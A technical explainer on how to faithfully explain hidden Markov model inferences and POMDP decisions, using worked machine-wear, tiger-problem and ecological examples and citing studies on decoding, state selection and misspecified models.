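For a hidden Markov model (HMM), the thing to explain is a conclusion about what happened, not an action or a policy. Suppose the factory can only listen to one of its machines, and records each minute as noisy or quiet. In the HMM for a worn bearing, the bearing is either rough or smooth. Both are equally likely at the start, and the bearing stays as it is from one minute to the next with probability 0.9. A minute is noisy with probability 0.9 if the bearing is rough and 0.1 if it is smooth. The recording is noisy, noisy, quiet, noisy. An engineer can explain what the model infers from it in three ways:

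| Question | Account | Answer for this recording |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most probable complete history? | Viterbi path | Rough in all four minutes |
| What was the state in each minute? | State probabilities | Rough with probability 0.97, 0.96, 0.79 and 0.89 |
| Why this diagnosis and not another? | Log-likelihood ratio, split into one term per minute | Depends on the rival diagnosis |

### Computing the path and the probabilities

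Let πⱼ be the probability of starting in state j, pᵢⱼ the probability of moving from i to j, and fⱼ(x) the probability of observing x in state j. The Viterbi algorithm works through the recording once and stores, for each state, the probability of the best path that ends there:

δ₁(j) = πⱼ fⱼ(x₁)

δₜ₊₁(j) = maxᵢ [δₜ(i) pᵢⱼ] × fⱼ(xₜ₊₁)

The algorithm also stores which previous state i gave each maximum. After the last observation, it takes the state with the highest score and follows the stored states back to the start. For the bearing, the resulting path has a probability of 0.77 given the recording.

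The state probabilities require totals over all paths instead of the best one. A forward pass uses the same recursion with a sum in place of the maximum:

αₜ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ [αₜ(i) pᵢⱼ] × fⱼ(xₜ₊₁)

A backward pass starts with β = 1 for every state at the last step and computes the probability of all later observations:

βₜ(i) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ fⱼ(xₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j)

The probability of state i at step t, given the whole recording, is αₜ(i)βₜ(i) divided by the sum of these products over all states. Posterior decoding chooses the most probable state at each step separately. Neither method has to list the paths. According to Mösching, Li and Munk (2023), in *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation*, the amount of computation for both grows in proportion to m²n for m states and n observations.

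The backward pass uses later observations to revise earlier probabilities, so its results can misrepresent what was known when a decision was made. Given the first three minutes of the recording, the probability that the bearing was rough in the third minute is 0.45. The noise in the fourth minute raises that probability to 0.79. If an alarm stayed silent at the end of the third minute, a faithful explanation would use 0.45, because the later figure was not yet available.

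### When the two decodings conflict

For the bearing, the Viterbi path and posterior decoding agree, but they can also contradict each other. Suppose a warning light comes on for any fault, so that it reveals nothing about which fault it is. State A is a wiring fault, B is a slipping belt and C is a snapped belt. The fault starts as A with probability 0.4 and as B with probability 0.6. A wiring fault stays a wiring fault, while a slipping belt either keeps slipping or snaps, with probability 0.5 each. Over two steps, only three histories are possible:

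| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, A | 0.4 |
| B, B | 0.3 |
| B, C | 0.3 |

The Viterbi path is A, A (a wiring fault at both steps), even though B (a slipping belt) is the more probable first state. Posterior decoding gives B at the first step (0.6 against 0.4) and A at the second (0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others). But the sequence B, A can't happen, because a slipping belt never turns into a wiring fault.

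Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A technician who read the Viterbi path as "it was probably the wiring" would be wrong, because the belt is at fault with probability 0.6. The wiring history is the most probable single history only because the model divides belt faults into two histories. If the technician merges B and C into a single label, "belt", the most probable history is belt, belt.

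Merging states in this way is easy in a small example but difficult in general. In *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models*, Soop and Lember (2025) note that finding the most probable sequence of labels is NP-hard when the model also contains details that the user doesn't care about. Posterior decoding avoids this difficulty because the probability of a label at one step is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

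### How often this happens with real data

Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, compared Viterbi and posterior decoding on 25,713 proteins. The observations were the amino acids along each protein, and the hidden states were six types of local structure. The Viterbi path was wrong at 59.7% of positions. Posterior decoding was wrong at 46.1%, but it returned an impossible path for 74% of the proteins.

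The Viterbi path was less accurate on average than a decoder that ignored the amino acids and used only the model's starting and transition probabilities. This may be partly because the model is very crude for proteins. The accuracy gap between the Viterbi path and posterior decoding was 13.6 percentage points on the protein data, but 7.5 on data simulated from fitted HMMs.

Even with a perfect model, the most probable path can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet nobody would expect to see it. For the same reason, a Viterbi path can leave out rare states that almost certainly occurred somewhere. Results for one protein of 149 positions, which Lember and Koloydenko describe as typical in several respects, show how little the probability of a path reveals about its accuracy. The probabilities in the last column follow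 from the log-probabilities they report:

| Path | Positions wrong | Probability of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Viterbi | 56.4% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Posterior decoding | 45.6% | 0 |
| Posterior decoding, possible paths only | 47.0% | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Equal-weight compromise | 54.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| True structure | 0% | 2 × 10⁻³² |

It is therefore risky to describe a Viterbi path as "the most probable explanation". In this case the path has a probability of less than one in ten billion, and the true sequence of hidden states is far less probable than that.

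### Compromises between the two

The simplest repair is to choose the possible path with the highest expected number of correct states. For the protein in the table, this lowers accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. For the warning light, it gives a tie between B, B and B, C, each with 0.9 expected correct states, compared with 0.8 for the Viterbi path and 1 for the impossible B, A. Lember and Koloydenko point out that a path must be compatible with every observation, so ruling out forbidden transitions, as some earlier work did, isn't enough.

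Another proposal, from a well-known tutorial on HMMs, was to maximise the expected number of correct pairs of neighbouring states. On the proteins, this still gave impossible paths in 71% of cases, including some where ordinary posterior decoding gave a possible one.

A hybrid decoder looks for the path that maximises

Σ log P(state at step t) + C × log P(whole path)

where both probabilities are conditional on the observations. With C = 0, this is posterior decoding, and as C grows, the result approaches the Viterbi path. For the warning light, any positive C below 0.41 gives a belt fault and any C above it gives a wiring fault. The model doesn't determine C, so an explanation based on a hybrid path should report the value used. Lember and Koloydenko suggest computing paths for a range of values, which would also show the user which parts of the history stay the same.

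Limiting the number of state changes may help people who have to read the result. Mösching and colleagues describe an existing method that finds the most probable path with a chosen number of segments (stretches in which the state stays the same). Their own, faster method repeatedly splits the sequence wherever two or three segments fit better than one, and it returns only paths that are possible under the model. However, the final path doesn't maximise any score defined in advance, so it is harder to explain why the method chose it over a similar one.

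### Why one diagnosis beat another

The Viterbi path and the state probabilities for the noisy machine depend on the bearing model being right. The noise might instead come from a dirty filter, which makes each minute noisy with probability 0.5, regardless of what happened before. To compare the two diagnoses, the engineer needs the probability of the recording under each model.

That probability is a product of one-step predictions. Let cₜ be the probability that a model gives to observation t after it has processed all the earlier ones. The forward pass produces these numbers anyway, because programs divide by them to keep α from becoming too small to store. The log-likelihood ratio then splits exactly into one term per observation:

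log [P(recording | bearing) / P(recording | filter)] = Σ log [cₜ(bearing) / cₜ(filter)]

| Minute | Sound | Bearing model | Filter model | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noisy | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Noisy | 0.756 | 0.5 | +0.41 |
| 3 | Quiet | 0.195 | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| 4 | Noisy | 0.469 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| All four | | 0.035 | 0.0625 | −0.59 |

The total is negative, so the recording favours the filter. If the two faults were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the filter is at fault is now 0.64. Most of the evidence for the filter comes from the quiet minute, because a rough bearing rarely falls silent.

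Each term depends on the observations before it, so an engineer can't read the terms as fixed weights for each kind of sound. The three noisy minutes sound the same but contribute 0, +0.41 and −0.06. Noise suggests a bearing when it comes straight after noise, but not when it follows a quiet minute.

A term also doesn't measure how the total would change without that observation. If a passing truck had drowned out the quiet third minute, the total would have been +0.81, making the bearing the likelier diagnosis. That is a change of 1.40, not 0.94, because the quiet minute also lowers the probability that the bearing model gives to noise in the fourth. The split is still useful for finding where in a recording the evidence came from. But it compares only these two models, so a large total can favour a model that fits the recording poorly if the other fits even worse.

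### States that someone has to name

The bearing's states have names because the example defined them. When analysts fit an HMM to unlabelled data, the software returns numbered states, and the analysts name them afterwards. Any explanation that uses these names depends on how the analysts chose them.

The state numbers are arbitrary. Swapping "state 1" and "state 2" throughout a model leaves the probability of every recording unchanged, so a model with four states has 24 equivalent numberings. Two runs of the same software may number the states differently, which statisticians call label switching. Describing each state by what it produces ("noisy 90% of the time") avoids confusion between runs.

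Models that differ in substance can also give identical predictions. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from animal tracking. The observations are the distances an animal covers between position readings. One model has a foraging state and a travelling state, and distances in the travelling state come from a mixture of two distributions. Another has a foraging state and two travelling states, one for each distribution, and each travelling step falls in one of the two at random. The two models predict exactly the same data, so no number of readings can show whether the animal has one way of travelling or two.

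How much this matters depends on where the states come from. McClintock, Langrock and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models*, describe survival models whose states are "alive" and "dead". The modeller fixes what these states mean by ruling out a return from death to life and any live sighting of a dead animal. In most models of animal movement, by contrast, the data alone determine the states, which may not correspond exactly to anything biologically meaningful. One of their examples has two states for a blue whale, which average 0.05 and 2.82 feeding lunges per dive and which they call low and high feeding activity. The 53 dives wouldn't justify the names "full" and "hungry", because they don't show how the whale felt.

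### Extra states that absorb what the model omits

Analysts often let a formula choose the number of states. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

L is the likelihood of the fitted model, p is its number of parameters and T is the number of observations. The preferred model has the lowest score, so a new state must improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its additional parameters.

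Pohle and colleagues tested both criteria on simulated movement data with two genuine states. In seven scenarios, the data had one feature that the fitted models lacked. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each scenario and compared models with two to five states:

| Feature missing from the fitted models | AIC chose too many states | BIC chose too many states |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers (0.5% of observations) | 100% | 70% |
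| Unusually long steps in one state | 100% | 100% |
| Day and night differences | 100% | 86% |
| Differences between individuals | 97% | 21% |
| Realistic lengths of stay in a state | 100% | 100% |
| Memory of the state before last | 100% | 98% |
| Correlation between steps within a state | 100% | 95% |
| None | 63% | 0% |

The extra states capture structure in the data that the model otherwise lacks. This does no harm if the model is used only for forecasting, and it may even help. But someone told that "the animal was in state 3" will look for a third kind of behaviour, when state 3 may represent 25 faulty GPS readings.

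A third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, was right more often in these tests because it favours states that produce clearly different observations. For the same reason, it can miss real states that produce similar observations. Resting and foraging animals, for example, may both cover very short distances.

### Antelopes that fell ill 79 times

In *Detecting disease progression from animal movement using hidden Markov models*, Kim, Michelot and colleagues (2025) tried to detect illness in 84 scimitar-horned oryx, a desert antelope that conservationists were reintroducing to Chad. During an outbreak in 2018, 38 of the animals died. The researchers fitted a model with four states, meant to represent healthy and exploring, healthy and resting, infected, and dead.

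With no restrictions on the transitions, the Viterbi paths showed the typical animal going from healthy to infected and back 79 times in less than three months. The average distance between readings in the "infected" state was 4 metres, less than the collars' error of about 10 metres. The state seems to have represented animals that were standing still, whether or not they were ill.

Kim and colleagues then constrained the model using field observations. Only one recovery was on record, so they set the probability of changing from infected to healthy to zero. They also allowed infection only while an animal was resting, because resting oryx crowd together in the shade. The new model correctly classified 33 of the 38 deaths, and its infected state matched long declines in movement.

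This is a clear improvement, but the deaths test the "dead" state more directly than the "infected" one. Only six of the animals had veterinary test results. For one oryx, the model inferred an infection followed by death, while a version that let disease status change only every three days inferred a sudden death without infection. The model's paths also can't be used as evidence that sick oryx don't recover, because the researchers built that assumption into the model.

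The model couldn't distinguish a "recovered" state from a "healthy" one in the oryx data, because recovered and healthy animals move in the same way and no oryx showed a long period of normal movement, then a decline, then a return to normal. On simulated animals that did recover, the model identified all the states almost perfectly.

### Emotional phases in a conversation

Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026), in *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, had a similar problem with rapid switching. They scored each utterance in 57 mock medical consultations for how positive and how energetic it was, then looked for lasting emotional phases. An ordinary HMM changed state 21 times per consultation, and more than half of its phases lasted for a single utterance. They compared it with a "sticky" model, which starts with a preference for staying in the same state and works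 out from the data how many states to use:

| Measure | Ordinary HMM | Sticky model |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a phase (utterances) | 3.04 | 9.66 |
| Phases of one utterance | 56% | 6% |
| Average log-likelihood | 45.61 | 44.19 |
| Agreement with reference labels (0 to 1) | 0.229 | 0.431 |
| Variation within a phase | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| Distance between phases | 0.469 | 0.339 |

The ordinary model fits slightly better, which again shows that fit is a poor guide to whether states make sense. But the sticky model finds longer phases partly because it is built to favour them. These phases also cover more varied emotions and differ less from one another, so an explanation such as "the patient was in a negative phase" is less specific than it sounds.

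The agreement score is weaker evidence than it looks because a language model, not a person, labelled the phases. Its instructions were to mark only changes big enough to alter a clinician's approach, which also favours long phases. Before comparing the labels, Ragu and Jonelagadda matched each model's arbitrary state numbers to the reference labels by choosing the pairing with the greatest overlap. For their charts, they numbered the states from least to most positive to keep the numbering consistent.

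The inferred sequence of states also depends on the choice of data. With the words alone, the sticky model changed state 5.3 times per consultation. Adding tone of voice raised this to 8.1, because patients often describe distressing things in a calm voice.

### Checking the states before using them to explain

Researchers have no agreed measure of whether an HMM's states are understandable. *Towards interpretability of Mixtures of Hidden Markov Models* (Safinianaini and Boström, 2021) found that earlier studies never defined the interpretability of HMMs and rarely measured it. The paper proposes using the entropy of the transitions, which is low when each state has one very likely successor. This measure favors patterns that are easy to describe, but it doesn't test whether the states are named correctly, so a model could score very well even if its "infected" state really means "standing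 still".

Pohle and colleagues recommend a slower procedure that relies on judgement. Analysts decide in advance which numbers of states are plausible, fit a model with each number, and look at what each state produces and when it occurs. They then examine the residuals, which measure how far each observation is from what the model predicted. If the residuals show a daily cycle, for example, the model lacks one, and extra states may be compensating for its absence. Analysts use the information criteria only as a guide.

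One study fitted hidden Markov models with different numbers of states to 25,103 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland. Biologists expected three or four kinds of behaviour, but AIC and BIC were both best with nine states, the most tried. The three states of the smallest of these models were easy to interpret as resting, foraging and moving. The four-state model added long-distance travel for about 6% of the time, which is unlikely for muskoxen in that area. In the five-state model, two states involved almost no movement, averaging 3.4 and 10.8 metres per hour, and the difference between them may have been GPS error. The residuals of every model showed a daily cycle that the models did not include.

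When several models remain plausible, Pohle and colleagues advise reporting all of them, which also helps a reader judge individual explanations. The three-state and four-state models of the muskox both include a resting state, so "she was resting" doesn't depend much on which model is used, but "she was travelling a long way" makes sense only with the fourth state.

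## Explaining actions taken without seeing the state

An operator who can only listen to a machine still has to decide whether to repair it. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the operator bases that decision on a belief about the machine's condition, formed from everything the operator has done and heard so far. An explanation has to cover how the operator arrived at the belief and why it justifies the action.

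### The same reading, two different actions

Suppose the factory repairs the three-state machine and runs it for one step. The machine is now worn with probability 0.2. Nobody can see wear, though a breakdown is obvious. A gauge gives one reading per step, which is noisy with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.3 if it is good.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the formula for updating a belief b after action a and observation o:

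b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over all states s gives the probability that the action leads to the new state s′. O is the probability of the observation in s′, and dividing by P makes the new probabilities add up to 1. After a noisy reading, the probability of wear is 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40.

For simplicity, we assume that the state becomes visible after this step. Repairing is then worth 64.41 in either state, while running is worth 77.12 if the machine is good and 52.22 if it is worn. Repairing is better if the probability that the machine is worn exceeds (77.12 − 64.41) / (77.12 − 52.22) = 0.51.

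| Event | Probability of wear | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One step of running after a repair | 0.20 | |
| Noisy reading | 0.40 | Run |
| No breakdown | 0.40 | |
| Noisy reading | 0.64 | Repair |

The probability stays at 0.40 in the third row because running adds wear but surviving is evidence against wear, and these effects cancel out.

The gauge gave the same reading before both actions, so "the gauge was noisy" explains neither action. A longer extract may not be enough either. After noisy, quiet, noisy, the probability of wear is 0.496 and the factory runs the machine. After noisy, quiet, noisy, quiet, noisy, the probability is 0.519 and the factory repairs the machine, although the last three readings are the same.

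The belief alone doesn't explain the action. An operator who hears that the machine is worn with probability 0.40 also needs to know the threshold, 0.51, to tell whether that is high or low. The threshold comes from the rewards and the state values.

The threshold is an approximation because it assumes the state will become visible, which it won't. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a fast method called QMDP makes the same assumption. Solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard if the horizon is finite, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. If the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. For most large POMDPs, a faithful explanation therefore has to describe an approximate calculation.

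### Putting the belief into words

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wrote sentence templates that a robot fills in from its POMDP. The templates cover the robot's belief ("I am 67% confident about this assessment"), the likely outcomes, its sensor readings, how often its sensors fail, and the rewards.

In the online experiment, a simulated robot scouted eight buildings and reported whether each was safe. Its human teammate then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen.

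For the always-correct robot, explanations made no significant difference. The results for the faulty robot were:

| Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Successful missions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 3.66 | 52.2% | 71.9% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 43.0% | 74.0% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 93.7% | 87.0% |
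| Confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 97.0% | 91.9% |

The two-sensor explanation left people unsure what to do when the camera detected nothing. The three-sensor explanation added a microphone that could pick up hostile conversation, so it gave people new evidence about the building as well as about the robot's reasoning. The confidence figure helped because it fell when the sensors disagreed.

These gains are large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers added the two successful explanations in a second round of the study, after the two-sensor version had failed. They also excluded 18 of the 220 participants for incomplete data, and all 18 were from groups that received explanations. People who saw only the confidence figure felt that they understood the robot's decision-making, although they couldn't have learned from the figure how the robot made decisions or that its camera was broken.

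People also handle probabilities inconsistently. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages ("67%") than with frequencies ("2 out of 3"), yet said they preferred words to numbers. In another study, people gave numbers less weight when they also had anecdotal evidence.

### Beliefs too large to state

The machine's belief is one number, but most beliefs consist of many. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States* that beliefs are intractable to compute for large problems. A system that can compute its belief still has to summarise it to explain an action.

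*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) describes a robot on a path with eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible combinations. The paper's method uses only the three probabilities for the current segment. An expert writes a rule with unknown values, such as "go fast if the segment is clear with probability at least x", and a solver finds the values that make the rule match as many recorded decisions as possible.

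The fitted rule was that the robot goes fast in any of these cases:

- the segment is clear with probability at least 0.910
- it is heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.013
- it is clear with probability at least 0.838 and lightly obstructed with probability at least 0.132

This rule failed to match 33 of 3,500 decisions. Most of these were close to the rule's boundaries, which is expected because the rule ignores the other seven segments. The method flagged four of the 33 as unexpected. In one, the robot went fast when all three levels of obstruction were almost equally likely. Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately misconfigured the planner to cause such errors, but the problem was too large for them to compute the right policy, so they had to judge the flagged decisions by hand.

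The expert must guess the rule's form in advance. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) uses a program that searches for the shortest logical rules consistent with examples from recorded runs, though someone still has to define which rules the program may consider.

### Comparing the policy with the user's own route

Mazzi and colleagues avoid "why not this instead?" questions because a planner that chooses one action at a time may not have the information to answer them. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, answer such questions for a policy computed in advance. The user draws an alternative path, and the method compares it with the policy by their expected features, which are occupancy frequencies for the events that earn rewards.

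In their first case study, a robot searches a grid for a missing target. Finding it earns 500, and visiting a certain cell of interest earns 3. The robot finds the target, and the user, who can now see where it was, asks why the robot didn't visit the cell of interest and then go straight there. The expected rewards in the table follow from the frequencies:

| | Frequency of visiting the cell | Frequency of finding the target | Expected reward | Reward in this run |
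|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 365.6 | 270.2 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150.1 | 334.2 |

The user's path would have been better in this run, but only because the user knew where the target was. Averaged over every place the target could have been, its reward is less than half that of the agent's path. An explanation based on this run alone would make the agent's good decision look like a mistake.

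Because the frequencies are discounted, a policy can score higher by finding the target sooner or by finding it more often. Kraske and colleagues leave the translation into plain language to future work. Their sample sentence, that the policy finds the target "about twice as often", does not distinguish between the two.

The comparison is also unfair to the user, because the robot's policy responds to what it observes while the user's path is a fixed list of moves. A person who picked up a faint sign of the target would turn towards it. This limitation, which Kraske and colleagues acknowledge, probably makes the user's idea look worse than it was.

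The method's explanations are better supported when the user's idea is impossible. In the second case study, the user asks why the robot never reached the most rewarding cell of interest. That cell's frequency is zero under both plans because the battery can't last long enough for the robot to get there.

### Replacing the belief with a small memory

A finite-state controller is a policy that uses a few memory states instead of a belief. Its action depends on the current memory state and observation, and each new observation can change the memory state. Researchers compute these controllers from POMDPs and extract them from recurrent neural networks.

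Some controllers are easy to explain. In the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100) and the other a reward (+10). Listening has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, starting from complete uncertainty, the optimal controller listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. This rule can be stated without mentioning the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side, which is 0.97 at that point. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five and the controller needs more memory states. There is no known limit, based on the size of the problem, to how many memory states a controller may need.

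For the worn machine, the factory can follow the rule "repair after two noisy readings in a row" by remembering only the previous reading. This rule differs from the 0.51 threshold after the readings noisy, quiet, noisy, quiet, noisy, when the threshold leads to repair and the simpler rule leaves the machine running. Repairing is then worth 64.41 and running 64.20, so the simpler rule loses only 0.21.

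Larger controllers are hard to read because each memory state has one table for choosing actions and another for switching memory states. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) turn each table into a decision tree using the usual splitting procedure. The trees reproduce the original policy exactly.

In one example, a mouse in a maze can see only which directions are open, so several places look the same. At places labelled "blue", it goes up in the first memory state and down in the second. It switches memory states when it reaches a "green" or "white" place. The memory state directly explains why the same observation led to different actions.

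The table gives sizes before and after the conversion for some of their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Memory states | Actions: table rows → tree nodes | Switching: table rows → tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel (6 × 6 grid) | 5 | 50 → 39 | 555 → 45 |
| Avoid (6 × 6 grid) | 9 | 447 → 209 | 121,837 → 1,381 |
| Intercept (7 × 7 grid) | 5 | 575 → 289 | 176,714 → 19,551 |
| Rocks (4 × 4 grid) | 52 | 627 → 740 | 22,634 → 3,578 |

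Across the 11 benchmarks in this set, the trees were smaller than the tables by an average factor of 1.7 for actions and 13.5 for switching. For a second set of 29, the factors were 1.66 and 5.54. Three controllers in the second set have only one memory state and so never switch. Without them, the switching factor is about 3.8. Despite these reductions, a tree with 19,551 nodes is still too large to read, and for rocks the action trees are larger than the tables.

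Even small trees may not be enough to explain a decision. In the refuel benchmark, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The rover's first memory state gives rules for going south, east, north and west. Azeem and colleagues found that a reader could easily turn such rules into sentences, but had to work out by hand that they meant "we are going in circles". They think a reader could not have got this insight from the original tables. They base these claims on their own reading of three case studies and did not test them with other people.

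The tiger controller's memory states count sounds, but software usually labels such states only with numbers. According to *dtControl2+ε* (2026), a test such as "automaton state ≤ 2" has no visible connection to the goal the memory tracks. Connecting them would require building the memory differently, in a way the model checker Storm doesn't yet support.

### Actions that only gather information

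*Before Agents Decide* (2026) adopts a distinction between epistemic actions, which uncover information, and pragmatic actions, which advance the task. A POMDP doesn't label its actions this way, because most do some of both, so an explanation has to identify which purpose mattered.

Suppose the factory can inspect the machine for a cost of 1, which takes no time and reveals its state. When the probability of wear is 0.40, running the machine without inspecting it is worth 67.16, and inspecting it first is worth 71.03. The inspection's immediate reward is a loss of 1. Splitting the value by reward type shows that inspecting first saves 7.20 in replacement costs, which is correct but puzzling, because an inspection doesn't repair the machine.

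The explanation is missing the later decision. The inspection has a 40% chance of finding wear. If it does, the factory will repair the machine instead of running it, and repairing is then worth 12.19 more than running. The information is therefore worth 0.4 × 12.19 = 4.88, well above the cost of 1. In *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) define this quantity as the expected value of information and prove that it is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

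They also warn against planners that treat the state as if it were known or about to become known. In their version of the tiger problem, listening is perfectly reliable, the right door gives a reward of 100, and the tiger's door gives 0. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of 50, while listening first is worth 99. A planner that considers only actions that would be best in some known state never listens, because listening is never the best action when the tiger's location is known.

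Arora and colleagues extend this criticism to QMDP, but QMDP's formula also gives listening a value of 99, because it assumes that the agent will know the state after any action. The planner would listen, but for the wrong reason, since it would give a free pause, which reveals nothing, an even higher value of 100. Saying that the agent listened "to find out where the tiger is" would not be faithful to that calculation.

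Saying that an agent listens to gain information can be false even when its policy is optimal. In the original tiger problem, with two steps left and no idea where the tiger is, the best policy is to listen twice. After one sound, the probability that the tiger is behind a particular door is at most 0.85. Opening the other door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with −1 for listening again. The first sound can't change the next action, so its information has no value. The agent listens only because opening a door has a lower expected reward.

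A tree can make a test's purpose clear by showing what depends on the result. In a heart disease model that Azeem and colleagues converted, the policy begins with an electrocardiogram, then recommends medication or more tests depending on the result. This first part of the policy recommends an invasive procedure only if a stress test is positive. Later parts choose between treatments at random, and Azeem and colleagues concede that these parts are hard to interpret and need a doctor's judgement.

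## Explanations of a model that does not match the world

A faithful explanation of a wrong model can give an operator a bad reason for acting, as in the example of the outdated replacement price. Anyone with a recent invoice could correct that price, but most errors in a model's probabilities, states and rewards are harder to notice.

### Probabilities estimated from a few cases

In the three-state machine, repairing a worn machine is worth 64.41. Running it for one more step is worth 67.97 − 31.5p, where p is the probability that it breaks. Repairing is therefore right only if p is above 0.113, and the factory has to estimate p from its records. Suppose these cover only 20 steps of running worn machines:

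| Breakdowns in 20 steps | Estimate of p | Advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | Run | It keeps production up and saves repair costs |
| 3 | 0.15 | Repair | It avoids replacement costs |

One more breakdown in the records, three instead of two, reverses the advice. If p is really 0.15, the records will contain two breakdowns or fewer about 40% of the time, and the factory will wrongly run its worn machines. If p is really 0.10, they will contain three or more about 32% of the time, and the factory will wrongly repair them. Recording 200 steps cuts the risk of wrongly running the machines to 6%, but the risk of wrongly repairing them only to 27%, because 0.10 is so close to the threshold.

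The reason given contains no clue to how few records support it.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found this problem in an MDP for treating sepsis. They rebuilt a published model from the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The model had 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In one state, where most measurements were normal, the policy recommended large amounts of both. Doctors had given this treatment to only six patients in that state, all of whom survived. They usually gave a little fluid and no vasopressors, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived.

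An explanation could correctly report that the aggressive treatment had the better survival rate, 100% against 92%. But if the true survival rate were 92% for both treatments, all six patients given the aggressive one would still survive about 60% of the time.

Planning makes such errors more likely, because a planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the estimates are noisiest for rare actions. Ji and colleagues found that in the 100 states where doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often, doctors had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment.

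### One state that should be two

Now suppose a machine that has just become worn breaks with probability 0.02 in the next step, while one that has been worn for longer breaks with probability 0.30. The best policy is to run a worn machine for one step and then repair it, which makes a good machine worth 81.05.

A model with a single "Worn" state can't represent this policy. Its one breakdown probability is an average of the two, and the average depends on what the factory was doing when it collected its records:

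| What the factory did with worn machines | Estimate of p | Model's advice | Actual value from Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran them until they broke | 0.234 | Repair at once | 77.12 |
| Ran them for one step, then repaired them | 0.02 | Never repair | 65.54 |

In the second row, the factory started with the best policy and ended up with a much worse one. It had never run a machine that had been worn for a long time, so its records made worn machines look safe. "Worn machines rarely break" would be a faithful explanation of the new policy, and the records would support it.

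The merged state has lost the Markov property, because what happens next depends on whether the machine was already worn one step earlier. An explanation that cites only the current state implies that this history is irrelevant. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which, after two states are merged, the previous action fully determines where a given action leads.

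Merging states is safe under strong lumpability, which requires all the states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each other group. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), the merged process has the Markov property for every starting distribution only if this condition holds. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates it with the weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow are equally likely to be followed by sun, so merging them into "bad weather" loses no information needed to predict sun. In an MDP, the condition must hold for every action, and the merged states must also have the same rewards.

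Published models often fail to meet such requirements. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. The reviewers judged that 17 modelled the problem incorrectly and six more had minor errors, mostly in the states and transitions.

They also repaired one of these models, in which an agent builds test attacks on websites. A single feature had stood for several kinds of HTML tag, so different attacks looked identical to the agent. Separating the kinds of tag raised the number of features from 47 to 53 and the average share of vulnerabilities found from 75.2% to 85.3%. With 20 training runs for each version, the confidence intervals overlap considerably (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

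### How long a state lasts

Every ordinary HMM assumes that the time spent in a hidden state follows a geometric distribution. If a state has a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step, it lasts 10 steps on average, but the most likely length is a single step, with probability 0.1. A stay of exactly 10 steps has probability 0.039, and half of all stays end within seven steps.

The assumption also means that the expected time left in a state doesn't depend on how long the state has already lasted. Suppose a machine has a cleaning cycle that always takes ten minutes. After nine minutes, an HMM with the correct average duration would still predict ten more.

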